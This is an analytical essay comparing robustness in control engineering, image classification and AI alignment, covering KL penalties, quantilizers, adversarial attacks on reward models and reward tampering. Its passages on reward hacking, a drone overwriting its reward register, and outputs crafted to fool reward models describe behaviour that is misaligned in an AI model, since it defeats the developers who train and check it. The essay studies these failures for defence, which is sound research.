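Suppose the drone's base policy takes its usual route 90% of the time and a new route 10% of the time. The usual route scores 0, the new one scores 3, and $\beta=1$. The best penalised policy weights each route by $\pi_0e^{\beta r}$, which gives 0.9 for the usual route and $0.1\times e^3\approx2.01$ for the new one. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.91, gives the probabilities.

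| | Usual route | New route |
|---|---|---|
| **Base policy** | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| **Reward** | 0 | 3 |
| **Best penalised policy** | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| **Opponent's reduction $D$** | −1.07 | 1.93 |
| **Worst-case reward** | 1.07 | 1.07 |

The opponent raises the reward for the usual route because the constraint then allows a lower reward for the new route. The two worst-case rewards are equal, which must be true if the best policy uses both routes, because otherwise the drone could do better by taking the route with the higher reward more often. A drone that always took the new route would have a proxy score of 3 but a worst-case reward of only $3-\log10\approx0.70$.

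When an agent makes many decisions in a row, the same constraint applies in every state. Brekelmans and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world with a reward of 5 for reaching a pill and a penalty of 1 for stepping into water. Next to the pill, the opponent did best by lowering the reward for moving towards the pill and raising it for moving towards the water. When the penalty on the policy was light, the opponent was weak and the agent headed almost straight for the pill.

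The worst-case value of 1.07 in the example equals $\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[e^{\beta r}]$, and economists and control engineers use a closely related formula. Risk-sensitive control minimises an expression of this form with costs in place of rewards, which gives large costs extra weight. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2006) connects risk-sensitive control to games in which a decision maker fears that the model is wrong by a limited KL divergence, also called relative entropy. In those games the KL divergence restrains an opponent who picks the probabilities of events, whereas in reward training it restrains the agent and the opponent picks the rewards.

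The theorem carries over to alignment in full, provided that the true reward is one the opponent could have chosen. The constraint $\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[e^{\beta D}]\le1$ implies that, on the base policy's own behaviour, the proxy does not overrate the reward on average. It also limits the error on any single action to

$$D(a)\le\frac1\beta\log\frac1{\pi_0(a)} .$$

With $\beta=1$, the theorem covers an error of up to 2.3 on an action the base policy takes one time in ten, and up to 13.8 on an action it takes one time in a million. The covered error therefore grows fairly slowly as actions become rarer. A designer can make $\beta$ smaller to cover larger errors, but the policy then stays closer to the base policy and improves less on it.

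### When the error has a heavy tail

Whether a KL penalty helps at all depends on how fast large errors become rare. A quantity has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$. If the error has a heavy tail, the average of $e^{\beta D}$ is infinite for every $\beta > 0$, so the theorem does not apply at any penalty strength.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the base policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. For any fixed $c$, such a policy can make outcomes that score above a high threshold $t$ happen with probability $c/t$, so that they contribute at least $c$ to the average score. As $t$ rises, these outcomes become rarer and the KL divergence shrinks to zero.

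Suppose a chatbot's answers score above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. With $c=10$ and $t=10{,}000$, the altered chatbot gives an answer scoring above 10,000 once in a thousand replies and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by at least about 10, and its KL divergence from the original chatbot is 0.02. Raising $t$ to a million reduces the divergence to 0.0003. If the scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would require a KL divergence of 50.

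If the extreme scores are errors, the chatbot's true quality has hardly changed. Its users get the same answers as before, except for the occasional one that the reward model wildly overrates. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. But they also proved that if true quality has no upper limit, and quality and error are independent and have light tails, then loosening the penalty makes the true quality of the best penalised policy rise without limit.

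Real reward models seem to be on the better side of this divide. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 strings written by a language model, and the scores mostly looked normally distributed. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A chatbot that used the best one in 1% of its replies would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. They could search only a tiny part of the space, though, and a more capable search might find higher scores.

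The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall under optimization, which would not happen if errors were light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality depended on each other in that case. Even an error that averages zero at every level of quality can do damage. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but makes large random errors on middling ones. If the system accepts only answers above a very high score, nearly all of them will be middling answers whose errors raised their scores.

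Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but it can introduce a new error. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a trading agent's real profits have heavy tails, and capping its rewards gives it no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one. They also caution that training may never find the policies in their proof, since other policies score well too, but the proof does show that a small KL divergence alone is not evidence of safety.

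### Limiting how often a rare action can happen

The altered chatbot had a low KL divergence because KL divergence averages over what the policy does, and the chatbot rarely did anything unusual. But it gave some answers a billion times as often as the original did. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* directly forbids this. In *when to use quantilization*, a $q$-quantilizer ranks the actions of a base distribution by their expected score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q=0.01$, the drone would choose at random among the best-scoring 1% of the flights it might ordinarily make.

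This never makes any action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. So for any cost $c$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb E_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\le\frac1q\,\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[c].$$

If one ordinary flight in a million ends in disaster, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ causes a disaster on at most one flight in 10,000. The bound requires no assumption about tails and no knowledge of which flights are dangerous. Best-of-$n$ sampling, one of Gao and colleagues' two methods, has a similar bound, because choosing from $n$ answers makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely.

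A quantilizer can have a much larger KL divergence than the altered chatbot, up to $\log(1/q)\approx4.6$ for $q=0.01$, and still be safer. But the bound is useful only if the base policy's expected cost is small. An improbable disaster can be so harmful that multiplying its probability by 100 is unacceptable. The bound also doesn't apply as it stands if an action's side effects can be very good as well as very bad. Selecting the top 1% may then lose some of the hidden benefits of ordinary flights. Those benefits count as negative costs, so the inequality no longer limits the loss.

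### The worst reward that correlates with the proxy

A more recent approach starts from what designers might plausibly know about their reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the true reward has a known correlation $\rho$ with the proxy on the behaviour of a reference policy. They look for the policy that does best under the worst such reward. Let $\hat r$ be the proxy, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on that behaviour. Measured in standard deviations of the true reward, a policy's improvement over the reference policy is then at least

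$$\rho\,\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi,\pi_0)-\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]^2}\,,\qquad \chi^2(\pi,\pi_0)=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{\pi_0(a)}-1 .$$

For tasks with several steps, the sums run over pairs of states and actions, weighted by how often the policy visits them.

In this example, the drone takes its usual route 80% of the time and each of two new routes 10% of the time. The proxy scores are 0, 3 and 3, which become −0.5, 2 and 2 after rescaling, and $\rho=0.8$. Always taking the same new route guarantees an improvement of only 0.26 standard deviations, while alternating between the two guarantees 1.6. The correlation determines how good the new routes are on average, but one may be much worse than the other, and their equal proxy scores don't show which.

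The $\chi^2$ divergence is far more sensitive to rare actions than KL divergence is. The $\chi^2$ divergence is about a million for the chatbot that gave extreme answers once in a thousand replies, so the formula doesn't guarantee any improvement. The opponent in this game is correspondingly stronger and can lower the reward of a one-in-a-million action by hundreds of standard deviations, whereas the KL constraint allowed a reduction of 13.8 points at $\beta=1$.

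Both approaches protect the agent only when its policy stays within the states the reference policy visits. A correlation measured on flights over one town does not limit the reward over another, so the opponent can make the reward there arbitrarily low.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on simulated traffic, a simulated pandemic, blood-sugar control, a tomato-watering grid world and a chatbot. It had a better worst-case return than ORPO, an earlier method that penalises the same divergence but relies on one fixed proxy, and it stayed competitive on the true reward. Some of the worst-case advantage comes from the tests, which computed the worst case over the same set of rewards that the method trains against. The designer also has to supply $\rho$, and Liu and colleagues' search chose values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood sugar.

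Checking whether a policy had entered unfamiliar situations was also difficult. The method trains a separate network to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each situation than the reference policy does. Training this network more thoroughly reduced visits to unfamiliar situations, even with the older method. In the pandemic and blood-sugar tests, the network detected no such visits, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed them.

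### The reward model as a target

When a reward is learned from people's preferences, the proxy is a neural network, with the same weakness to adversarial examples as an image classifier. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that this weakness undermines many alignment plans, because they use a helper network to train or check the main system. If the helper supplies the training signal, the main system can do well in training by fooling it. The essay rates the risk of exploitation as high for learned reward models and lower for imitation, where the main system gains little by fooling anything.

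The essay cites a result from the game of Go as evidence that even a very capable helper could be easy to fool. FAR.AI researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, a program that plays better than any human, and it beat KataGo in 97% of games. Go may be unlike language, but the designers of Go programs have every reason to make them hard to beat.

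In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used attacks on reward models as a training method. They trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scored highly and a second scored very low. A large disagreement suggested that the first model was wrong. Human judges examined about 50 attacks on each of three leading reward models and agreed that the attack had succeeded in 100% of cases for one model, 83% for another and 79% for the third, which had 340 billion parameters. One model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to answers without punctuation.

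Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as examples of bad answers, trained a new reward model, and attacked it again. After two rounds, their attack stopped working. A chatbot trained with the retrained reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained with an ordinary reward model. The procedure took 672 hours of processor time instead of 224. In a test where another reward model stood in for human judgement, the chatbot's peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality declined later and less.

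Disagreement between reward models is an unreliable sign of low quality in ordinary use. Its correlation with quality was −0.05 on a chatbot's normal answers and −0.70 on the answers written to attack the model. The attack also misses any error that both reward models share. If both score confident nonsense too highly, their scores will agree, and the training data will contain nothing to correct the error.

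Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tried several attacks on the same reward models. They edited answers that people had rejected, in up to 512 steps, to try to make the reward model prefer them to the better answer. The table shows how often this worked before and after training against a mixture of attacks, with the average number of edits in brackets.

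| How the attacker chose edits | Ordinary reward model | Hardened reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple misspellings, deletions and swaps | 93.3% (98) | 62.7% (276) |
| Word swaps guided by the reward model's gradient | 95.3% (94) | 64.7% (272) |
| Plausible word swaps suggested by a language model | 99.3% (49) | 97.0% (83) |

The last of these attacks, which was not in the training mixture, still succeeded almost every time, although it needed more edits. Even so, chatbots trained with the hardened models drifted less from their starting point, and a language model acting as judge preferred their answers to the ordinary chatbot's, in one comparison by 46.1% to 39.9%, with the rest tied. Training does not necessarily lead a chatbot to the attack a researcher would choose, so a reward model can become more useful without becoming hard to break.

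### Tampering with the reward

So far the agent has exploited a reward that it can't alter. A drone might also change the reward itself, for example by overwriting the part of its memory, the register, that stores the score. This is reward tampering, and *The Hammer and the Nuke*, a web essay, uses robust control's kind of game to analyse it. Write $R$ for the intended reward and $\nu$ for the change that tampering makes, so that the agent observes $R+\nu$. In the usual game over corrupted rewards, an opponent chooses $\nu$ to hurt the agent. A tampering agent chooses $\nu$ to benefit itself:

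$$\max_\pi\min_{\nu}\ \mathbb E_\pi[R+\nu]\qquad\text{becomes}\qquad\max_\pi\max_{\nu\in\mathcal N_\pi}\mathbb E_\pi[R+\nu].$$

The set $\mathcal N_\pi$ depends on the policy, because the agent's own actions determine which changes are within reach.

The essay concludes that worst-case robustness does not carry over to tampering but invariance does. Its argument about worst-case robustness is sound for the game it describes, since a drone that performs well even when somebody lowers its readings may still raise them itself when it can.

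But worst-case robustness can discourage tampering when the agent observes a proxy reward and the opponent chooses the true reward, as in the theorems of Husain and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues. Tampering makes the proxy overestimate the true reward, and this opponent subtracts overestimates. The protection holds only while the inflated reading stays within the allowed set. Suppose the base policy overwrites the register on one flight in a million, honest delivery earns 1, and $\beta=1$. If tampering earns 10, the best policy under the KL penalty tampers on 0.8% of flights. If tampering earns 20, it tampers on 99.4%. A KL penalty of this strength therefore can't prevent tampering when the register can hold very large numbers.

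The essay calls a policy *tampering-invariant* if its actions don't depend on the state of the reward channel. With such a policy, the drone would fly the same way whether its register held 1 or a billion. According to the essay, tampering would then not change the drone's behaviour, so the drone would have no incentive to tamper.

Invariance rules out policies that respond to a tampered reward, but it allows policies that tamper without reading the register, and training can favour them. For example, a drone might begin every flight by sending the command that overwrites the register, and never read the register at all. Its actions are the same whatever the register holds, so it is perfectly invariant. If training uses the register's value as the reward, it will favour this drone over one that delivers parcels.

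The essay also relies on certified methods, such as randomized smoothing and networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant, for the necessary invariance. Those certificates cover only changes below some radius, but tampering can move the register from 1 to the largest number it can hold. Full invariance requires a Lipschitz constant of 0 with respect to the register, which designers can get without any certificate by not connecting the register to the policy's input. Invariance is harder to achieve if the same information reaches the drone by other routes, such as a status light that its camera can see. The essay lists deciding what counts as the reward channel as an open question, along with agents that rewrite their own policy or build successors.

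Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed that an agent should judge possible futures by its current reward function, even if it has a different one in those futures. A plan to overwrite the register then has no value unless it also gets parcels delivered. This kind of invariance comes closer to the goal because the evaluation is insensitive to tampering, whatever the policy's inputs are. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) applies the idea to agents that learn from stored experience. The method forecasts the effect of individual training updates and filters them accordingly, so it doesn't need a trusted reference policy. In the settings tested, it reached the best possible return, while ORPO-type penalties often could not both prevent reward hacking and let the agent learn the best policy. Such an agent still depends on its current reward function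 being right.

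## What robustness costs in each field

Protecting against a wrong reward lowers performance if the reward turns out to be right. In the example with two routes, the KL penalty made the drone take the new route only 69% of the time. If that route's score of 3 was correct, the drone gave up nearly a third of the reward it could have received. Control engineers and machine-learning researchers report losses too, and researchers in all three fields describe a trade-off between robustness and performance. But the losses have different causes, and only some are unavoidable.

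### Bode's sensitivity integral

In control, the trade-off concerns $S=1/(1+L)$, the share of a change in the target that the drone fails to follow. $|S|$ is also the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a gust. Feedback cuts the effect to a tenth at a frequency where $|S|=0.1$ and doubles it where $|S|=2$. A higher peak in $|S|$ means a more fragile loop, because the inverse of the peak is the shortest distance between $L$ and −1, the value at which the loop is at the edge of instability. So a designer wants $|S|$ to be small at the frequencies that matter and not large at any frequency.

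Hendrik Bode's integral limits how far anyone can have both:

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega=\pi\sum_i \mathrm{Re}(p_i).$$

The $p_i$ are the unstable poles of $L$, which describe how fast parts of the loop would diverge without feedback. If there are none, the right side is zero, and any reduction at some frequencies requires an equal amount of amplification at others, measured on a logarithmic scale. The equation holds for a single linear loop that is stable with feedback and whose $L$ falls off at least as fast as $1/\omega^2$ at high frequencies (Frazzoli, 2011, *Bode's Sensitivity Integral*).

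The last condition holds for real machines because they respond late. If $L$ behaves like $a/s^2$ at high frequencies, then at frequency $\omega$ it is close to $-a/\omega^2$, a small negative number. The correction arrives half a cycle late, so it pushes the same way as the gust and makes $|S|$ slightly greater than 1. Cauchy's theorem in complex analysis gives the exact total. The theorem applies because a stable system that cannot react before its input arrives has no poles in the right half of the complex plane.

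This law does not apply to the linear quadratic regulator, because its $L$ falls off only as $1/\omega$, which adds a negative term to the integral. The regulator guarantees $|1+L|\ge1$, so $|S|$ never exceeds 1. For the drone whose tilt follows $\dot x=0.75x+u+w$, the regulator $u=-2x$ gives a total of $-0.25\pi$, and feedback reduces the effect of gusts at every frequency. But this model assumes that the rotors respond instantly. With any rotor lag, however short, the total becomes $0.75\pi$.

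Suppose feedback must cut gusts to a tenth at all frequencies up to 2 radians per second. This contributes $-2\ln10\approx-4.6$ to the integral. Suppose also that the controller spreads the necessary amplification evenly up to the highest frequency it can control, and has no effect above that. The amplification is then:

| | Control up to 20 rad/s | Control up to 5 rad/s |
|---|---|---|
| **Drone stable without feedback** | 1.3 | 4.6 |
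| **Drone with an unstable pole at 2 rad/s** | 1.8 | 38 |

In the worst case, $L$ passes so close to −1 that a model error of about 3% can destabilise the loop.

Stein (2003) argues in the lecture *Respect the Unstable* that a controller can spread the amplification thinly enough to do no harm only if the loop behaves very precisely over a wide range of frequencies. Real machines stop matching their models above some frequency, because parts bend, hydraulics lag and computers sample only so often. Stein calls this frequency the available bandwidth.

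Stein's main example is the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. It had an unstable pole at 6 rad/s and, by Stein's estimate, an available bandwidth of 40 rad/s, and its designers wanted good performance up to 3 rad/s. From the integral, Stein worked out that the peak of $|S|$ had to be at least

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{\pi\times6+3}{40}\Big)\approx1.7 .$$

A controller close to this limit had a phase margin of 35 degrees, but military rules required 45. Several design teams looked for a better controller before accepting that none existed. The aircraft flew only because it got an exemption.

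In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer checked this at NASA with detailed models. The integral held across three versions of one X-29 loop, which had different peaks but the same total, $\pi$ times the unstable pole. Stein had treated the available bandwidth as a property of the hardware, but Grauer found that the control law had raised it from about 25 to 40 rad/s. For a newer aircraft, the X-59, estimates from the hardware alone were too optimistic. Grauer concludes that Stein's calculation gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design. Although the integral is exact, the limit it places on a particular machine's robustness depends on the available bandwidth, which engineers can only estimate.

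### Accuracy and robustness in image classifiers

A more robust image classifier may be less accurate on unaltered images. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and fitted a curve to the results. On that curve, the change an attack makes to an image is about two thirds smaller at 80% accuracy than at 60%. This is a correlation among existing models, so it doesn't show whether a better model could avoid the tradeoff.

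*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a case where no model can be both robust and as accurate as possible. In this example, the label is 1 for pictures of landing pads and −1 for everything else. Each picture has one strong feature, also 1 or −1, which matches the label 95% of the time. It also has 10,000 weak features, which are independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 for landing pads and −0.03 for everything else. One weak feature is nearly useless, but the mean of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

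An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can make a pad's weak features look exactly like those of something else, but can't do the same to its strong feature. Without an attacker, the only pictures that combine the strong feature of a pad with the weak features of something else are the 5% of non-pads whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier with an overall error of 1% can misclassify at most a fifth of these pictures as pads. Under attack, 95% of real pads look just the same, so the classifier recognizes at most a fifth of them as pads. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most $0.95\times0.2=19\%$.

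A classifier with a standard accuracy of $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attacker. More training data cannot remove the trade-off, because even the best possible classifier for unaltered pictures relies on the weak features.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real images are different. They measured the largest single-pixel difference between images of different classes and looked for the closest pair in each of four training sets:

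| Images | Usual attack size | Closest pair from different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

Yang and colleagues left out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. If classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can give each image the label of the nearest class. An image that moves by less than $r$ is still closer to its own class than to any other, so this classifier is perfectly accurate and robust up to $r$. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods. The most robust networks they tested did much better on training images than on new ones. Dropout, a standard remedy for that problem, improved accuracy on both original and perturbed images for two of the training methods.

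The proof is sound, but the measurements support it less than they seem to. In a sample of 50,000 pictures from the constructed example of Tsipras and colleagues, with 10,000 random features each, the closest two with different labels will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, which is over sixty times the attack size. The example would therefore pass the separation test easily, although no classifier for it is both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that distances within a sample don't establish what is true of all images.

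Human vision is better evidence that an accurate and robust classifier exists, although Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score below the best models on some benchmarks. But learning such a classifier from a realistic amount of data may be impossible. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a family of artificial problems. Each example is a corner of a high-dimensional cube, plus one extra coordinate whose sign gives the label. The label can be any function of the corner. An ordinary learner reads the extra coordinate and is always right. A small change can reverse that coordinate's sign, so a robust learner has to ignore it and learn the label of each corner separately. With 30 dimensions there are about a billion corners. A perfectly robust classifier exists for each of these problems, but a learner can't find it without seeing most of the corners.

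In 2026, networks trained to be robust still lose accuracy, as Bunzel's comparison shows, but certifying their robustness has become faster. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, built networks that label every pixel of a street scene, with accuracy they call competitive, and computed certificates about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing. Nobody has shown that real photographs resemble the constructed example of Tsipras and colleagues, so the loss of accuracy could still be due to the data and training methods in use. In control, Bode's integral applies to every controller that stabilises the loop, so a better controller can't remove the trade-off.

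### Three costs for one linear system

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti looked for a trade-off of the machine-learning kind in control. Their 2020 paper, *Accuracy prevents robustness in perception-based control*, proved that one exists, but did not say how large it is. Lee and colleagues worked out its size in their 2023 paper on adversarially robust control, for linear systems that face random noise $w$ and a disturbance $\delta$ chosen by an opponent. With $z_t$ for the output that the controller should keep small, the *adversarial cost* is

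$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac1T\ \mathbb E_w\Big[\max_{\sum_t\|\delta_t\|^2\le T\varepsilon}\ \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|z_t\|^2\Big].$$

The opponent sees the noise so far but not future noise, and $\varepsilon$ limits the average energy of the disturbance. Setting $\delta=0$ gives the *nominal cost*, which the LQG controller minimises. Setting the noise to zero gives the *robust cost*, which an H-infinity controller minimises. Minimising the adversarial cost is a problem between these two. Like the objective in adversarial training, the adversarial cost is an average of a maximum.

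Designing a controller to withstand the opponent raises its nominal cost. Lee and colleagues bound this increase from above and below for the case where sensors measure the whole state. When the penalty $\gamma$ on the opponent is large, both bounds shrink as $1/\gamma^4$, so doubling $\gamma$ divides them by about 16. The upper bound is larger when the system is hard to control, meaning that the actuators can barely move the state in some direction. The lower bound is larger when disturbances can easily move the state despite the feedback.

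Robustness adds more to the tilting drone's average cost when the drone is harder to control. With $\gamma=8/3$ and random gusts, the game's controller has an average cost only 1% higher than the regulator's. If the rotors are half as strong, so that $\dot x=0.75x+0.5u+w$, the game's controller has a cost 40% higher than the regulator's with the same $\gamma$. Weaker rotors need much larger commands to provide the same protection, and those commands raise the average cost even in ordinary wind.

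When the controller has to estimate the state, the performance lost to robustness also depends on how well the sensor readings determine the state. In a one-dimensional test of the estimation problem, the lower bound on this loss followed the true value closely, but the upper bound was too high by several orders of magnitude. The bounds are therefore more useful for identifying what affects the loss than for estimating its size.

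Lee and colleagues also studied a pole balanced on a cart, with a camera tracking a single point on the pole. A lower point gives less information about the pole's angle. In the linearized model, lowering the point made the trade-off more severe. They also simulated the full nonlinear equations, with random noise and no opponent, for points at 85%, 90% and 95% of the pole's length. The adversarially robust controller had a clearly lower cost than LQG at all three points, and its advantage grew as the point moved down.

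Here robustness improved ordinary performance, because LQG is optimal only for the linearized model and the robust controller coped better with that model's errors. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* reports a similar result from a simulation of a Boeing 747. The controller with the lowest nominal cost did best under the noise it was designed for, but the adversarially robust one did best when the average of the noise drifted slowly. The theorems quantify the performance lost to robustness when the nominal model is exactly right, but real systems rarely match their models exactly.

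### Does a robust goal cost anything?

Alignment researchers sometimes speak of an "alignment tax", which can mean reward that a system gives up, extra computing and labour, or abilities that its developers hold back. No counterpart of Bode's integral is known for goals. The theorem about minimax regret suggests that making a goal robust need not reduce performance in training, because its guarantee covers every mixture of situations, including the training mixture. For example, a drone that flies to customers in every town loses nothing in the town with red pads.

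This relies on the drone seeing which kind of town it is in. Suppose it can't, and that turning left delivers the parcel in 99% of towns and turning right in the other 1%. Always turning left succeeds 99% of the time but has a regret of 1 in the rare towns. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret tosses a coin and succeeds half the time in every town. This drop in average success has the same cause as the one in Tsipras and colleagues' constructed example, where the attacker makes two kinds of picture look alike although they need different labels. Better sensors can prevent the drop for the drone, because nobody is disguising the towns.

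A KL penalty protects a policy against errors in the reward, but if the reward was correct, the policy can earn less than it would without the penalty. The loss is at most the largest overestimate of the best action's reward that the penalty covers, so stronger protection allows a larger loss. For the new route, the limit is 2.3 and the actual loss is 0.93.

Most other evidence about what robustness requires comes from single experiments and is mixed. Bukharin and colleagues' hardened reward model needed extra computing, while regret-based training needed fewer steps than ordinary training in one of the mouse mazes. Neither result shows what it would take to give a more capable system a robust goal.

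Developers can also easily measure the wrong loss. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, stopping optimization when true quality peaked gave better answers than continuing, but a lower proxy score. A developer who saw only the proxy score would have recorded this improvement as a loss. Even a real loss of skill can be desirable if the system has the wrong goal.

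## What happens outside the assumed set of changes

Robustness protects a system only against the changes in the stated set. Someone has to choose that set, and if they choose badly, the system can fail even though the proof is correct. This happened to control engineers around 1980.

### Adaptive controllers and the missing fast dynamics

An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains while it runs. Engineers wanted such controllers for high-performance aircraft, which fly in a wide range of conditions. By the end of the 1970s, they had stability proofs for several designs. *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982) tested these designs on a plant that violated one assumption of the proofs.

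In their example, the nominal model is $2/(s+1)$, but the real plant also has a fast part:

$$\tilde P(s)=\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}.$$

The controller sends the command $u=-Ky+k_r r$, where $y$ is the output and $r$ the target. It tries to make the plant behave like a reference model, $3/(s+3)$. Without the fast part, $K=1$ and $k_r=1.5$ would achieve this exactly. The controller has to find these values as it runs, so it compares the plant's output with the reference model's and uses the difference $e$ to adjust both gains:

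$$\dot K=e\,y,\qquad \dot k_r=-e\,r .$$

If the output is positive and too high, for example, $K$ rises and pulls it down.

The fast part changes the plant's response by only 13% at 1 radian per second. A fixed controller with $K=1$ passes the small-gain test, with a peak of about 0.21 against a limit of 1, and the loop stays stable for any positive fixed $K$ up to about 17. But the nominal model is stable for every positive $K$, so a designer who trusts it has no reason to stop $K$ from growing.

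Rohrs and colleagues first used a target that included a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second. At that frequency, the loop's output lags by half a cycle (180 degrees), so adjustments that should have reduced the error increased it. The gains grew until the system became unstable. With a slightly larger sine wave at 8 radians per second, the lag was 133 degrees and the system settled.

Small disturbances caused a different failure. When the target is zero, the reference model's output is zero too, so $e=y$ and $\dot K=y^2$. Because $y^2$ is never negative, a constant disturbance in the measured output makes $K$ rise, whether the disturbance is positive or negative. A smaller disturbance only slows the rise. In one simulation, a constant disturbance of $3\times10^{-6}$ made the system unstable after the output had looked settled for a long time.

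The proofs assumed that the designer knew how many poles and zeros the plant had, so they allowed for large errors in its coefficients but no extra dynamics. With that knowledge, the designer could keep the lag in a crucial part of the loop below 90 degrees at every frequency. But real machines always have additional fast dynamics and small delays, which can push the lag past 90 degrees. As Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) put it, the property that was supposed to ensure robustness is not itself robust. Rohrs and colleagues considered several designs and concluded that engineers could not use any of them with confidence.

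The field kept adaptive control and changed its assumptions. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, describe two kinds of remedy. One is to keep the target signal varied enough that the data continue to determine the right gains. The other is to change the adjustment rule, which they compare to regularization in machine learning. For example, a designer can add a leak that pulls $K$ back towards zero:

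$$\dot K=e\,y-0.01K .$$

With a target of zero and a constant disturbance of 0.5, the leak makes $K$ settle at about 1.5 instead of drifting past 17. But the leak also pulls $K$ away from its ideal value when there is no disturbance, so the controller follows the reference model less closely.

Another change is to confine the gains to a fixed range. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) proves that this keeps every signal bounded for a certain class of fast dynamics, and calculates the class and the range for Rohrs's example. A bounded error can still be large. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019), which compares unmodelled dynamics with unseen data in machine learning, notes that guarantees in this area are often not global, so they may hold only near the conditions the designer assumed. Even so, these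 results rest on an assumption that an engineer can investigate, which replaced one that is false for every real machine.

### Measuring a plant

Engineers choose the weight $W_2$, their bound on the model's relative error, to cover the errors found in repeated measurements of the plant's frequency response. They feed sine waves into the plant, one frequency at a time, and record how much the output grows or shrinks and how far it lags. On Rohrs's plant, this would reveal an error of 13% at 1 radian per second, 60% at 5, and 113% at 16.1, so measurements that stopped at 1 radian per second would miss the much larger errors at higher frequencies.

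The engineer has no measurements above the highest frequency tested and usually assumes that the error keeps growing there, so the controller must respond weakly at those frequencies. A machine that needs feedback to stay upright, such as the drone, is harder to measure because a controller must already be running during the test. The test signal must be strong enough to stand out from the noise but not so strong that it disrupts the machine. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace this conflict to Alexander Feldbaum, who argued in 1960 that controlling an uncertain system takes both probing and caution.

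An engineer who measures still has to take the leap of faith that Doyle and colleagues acknowledged, but starts from a measured number and can measure again when the machine changes.

### Do small changes match real attacks?

Someone defending an image classifier has no comparable way to measure attackers. Researchers usually choose a pixel limit because it is easy to state and to compare across papers. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that most papers on defences against small changes therefore study "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. A real attacker seldom has to start from somebody else's image and change it imperceptibly. They propose to classify attacks by what the attacker is free to supply, from the most restricted to the least:

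| What the attacker may supply | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody can detect | A photograph with slightly altered pixels |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or filmed from a television screen |
| Any input that seems ordinary | An advertisement whose sound gives a voice assistant a hidden command |
| Any input with the required content | Malware that still does its job |
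| Any input at all | A prompt written to get past a chatbot's restrictions |

Viewers of the boxing match want the attack to succeed, so they will put up with a wide border or a tilted picture as long as they can follow the fight. Cropping changes nearly every pixel by a large amount, so a certificate that covers changes of up to 8/255 per pixel gives the broadcaster no protection against it.

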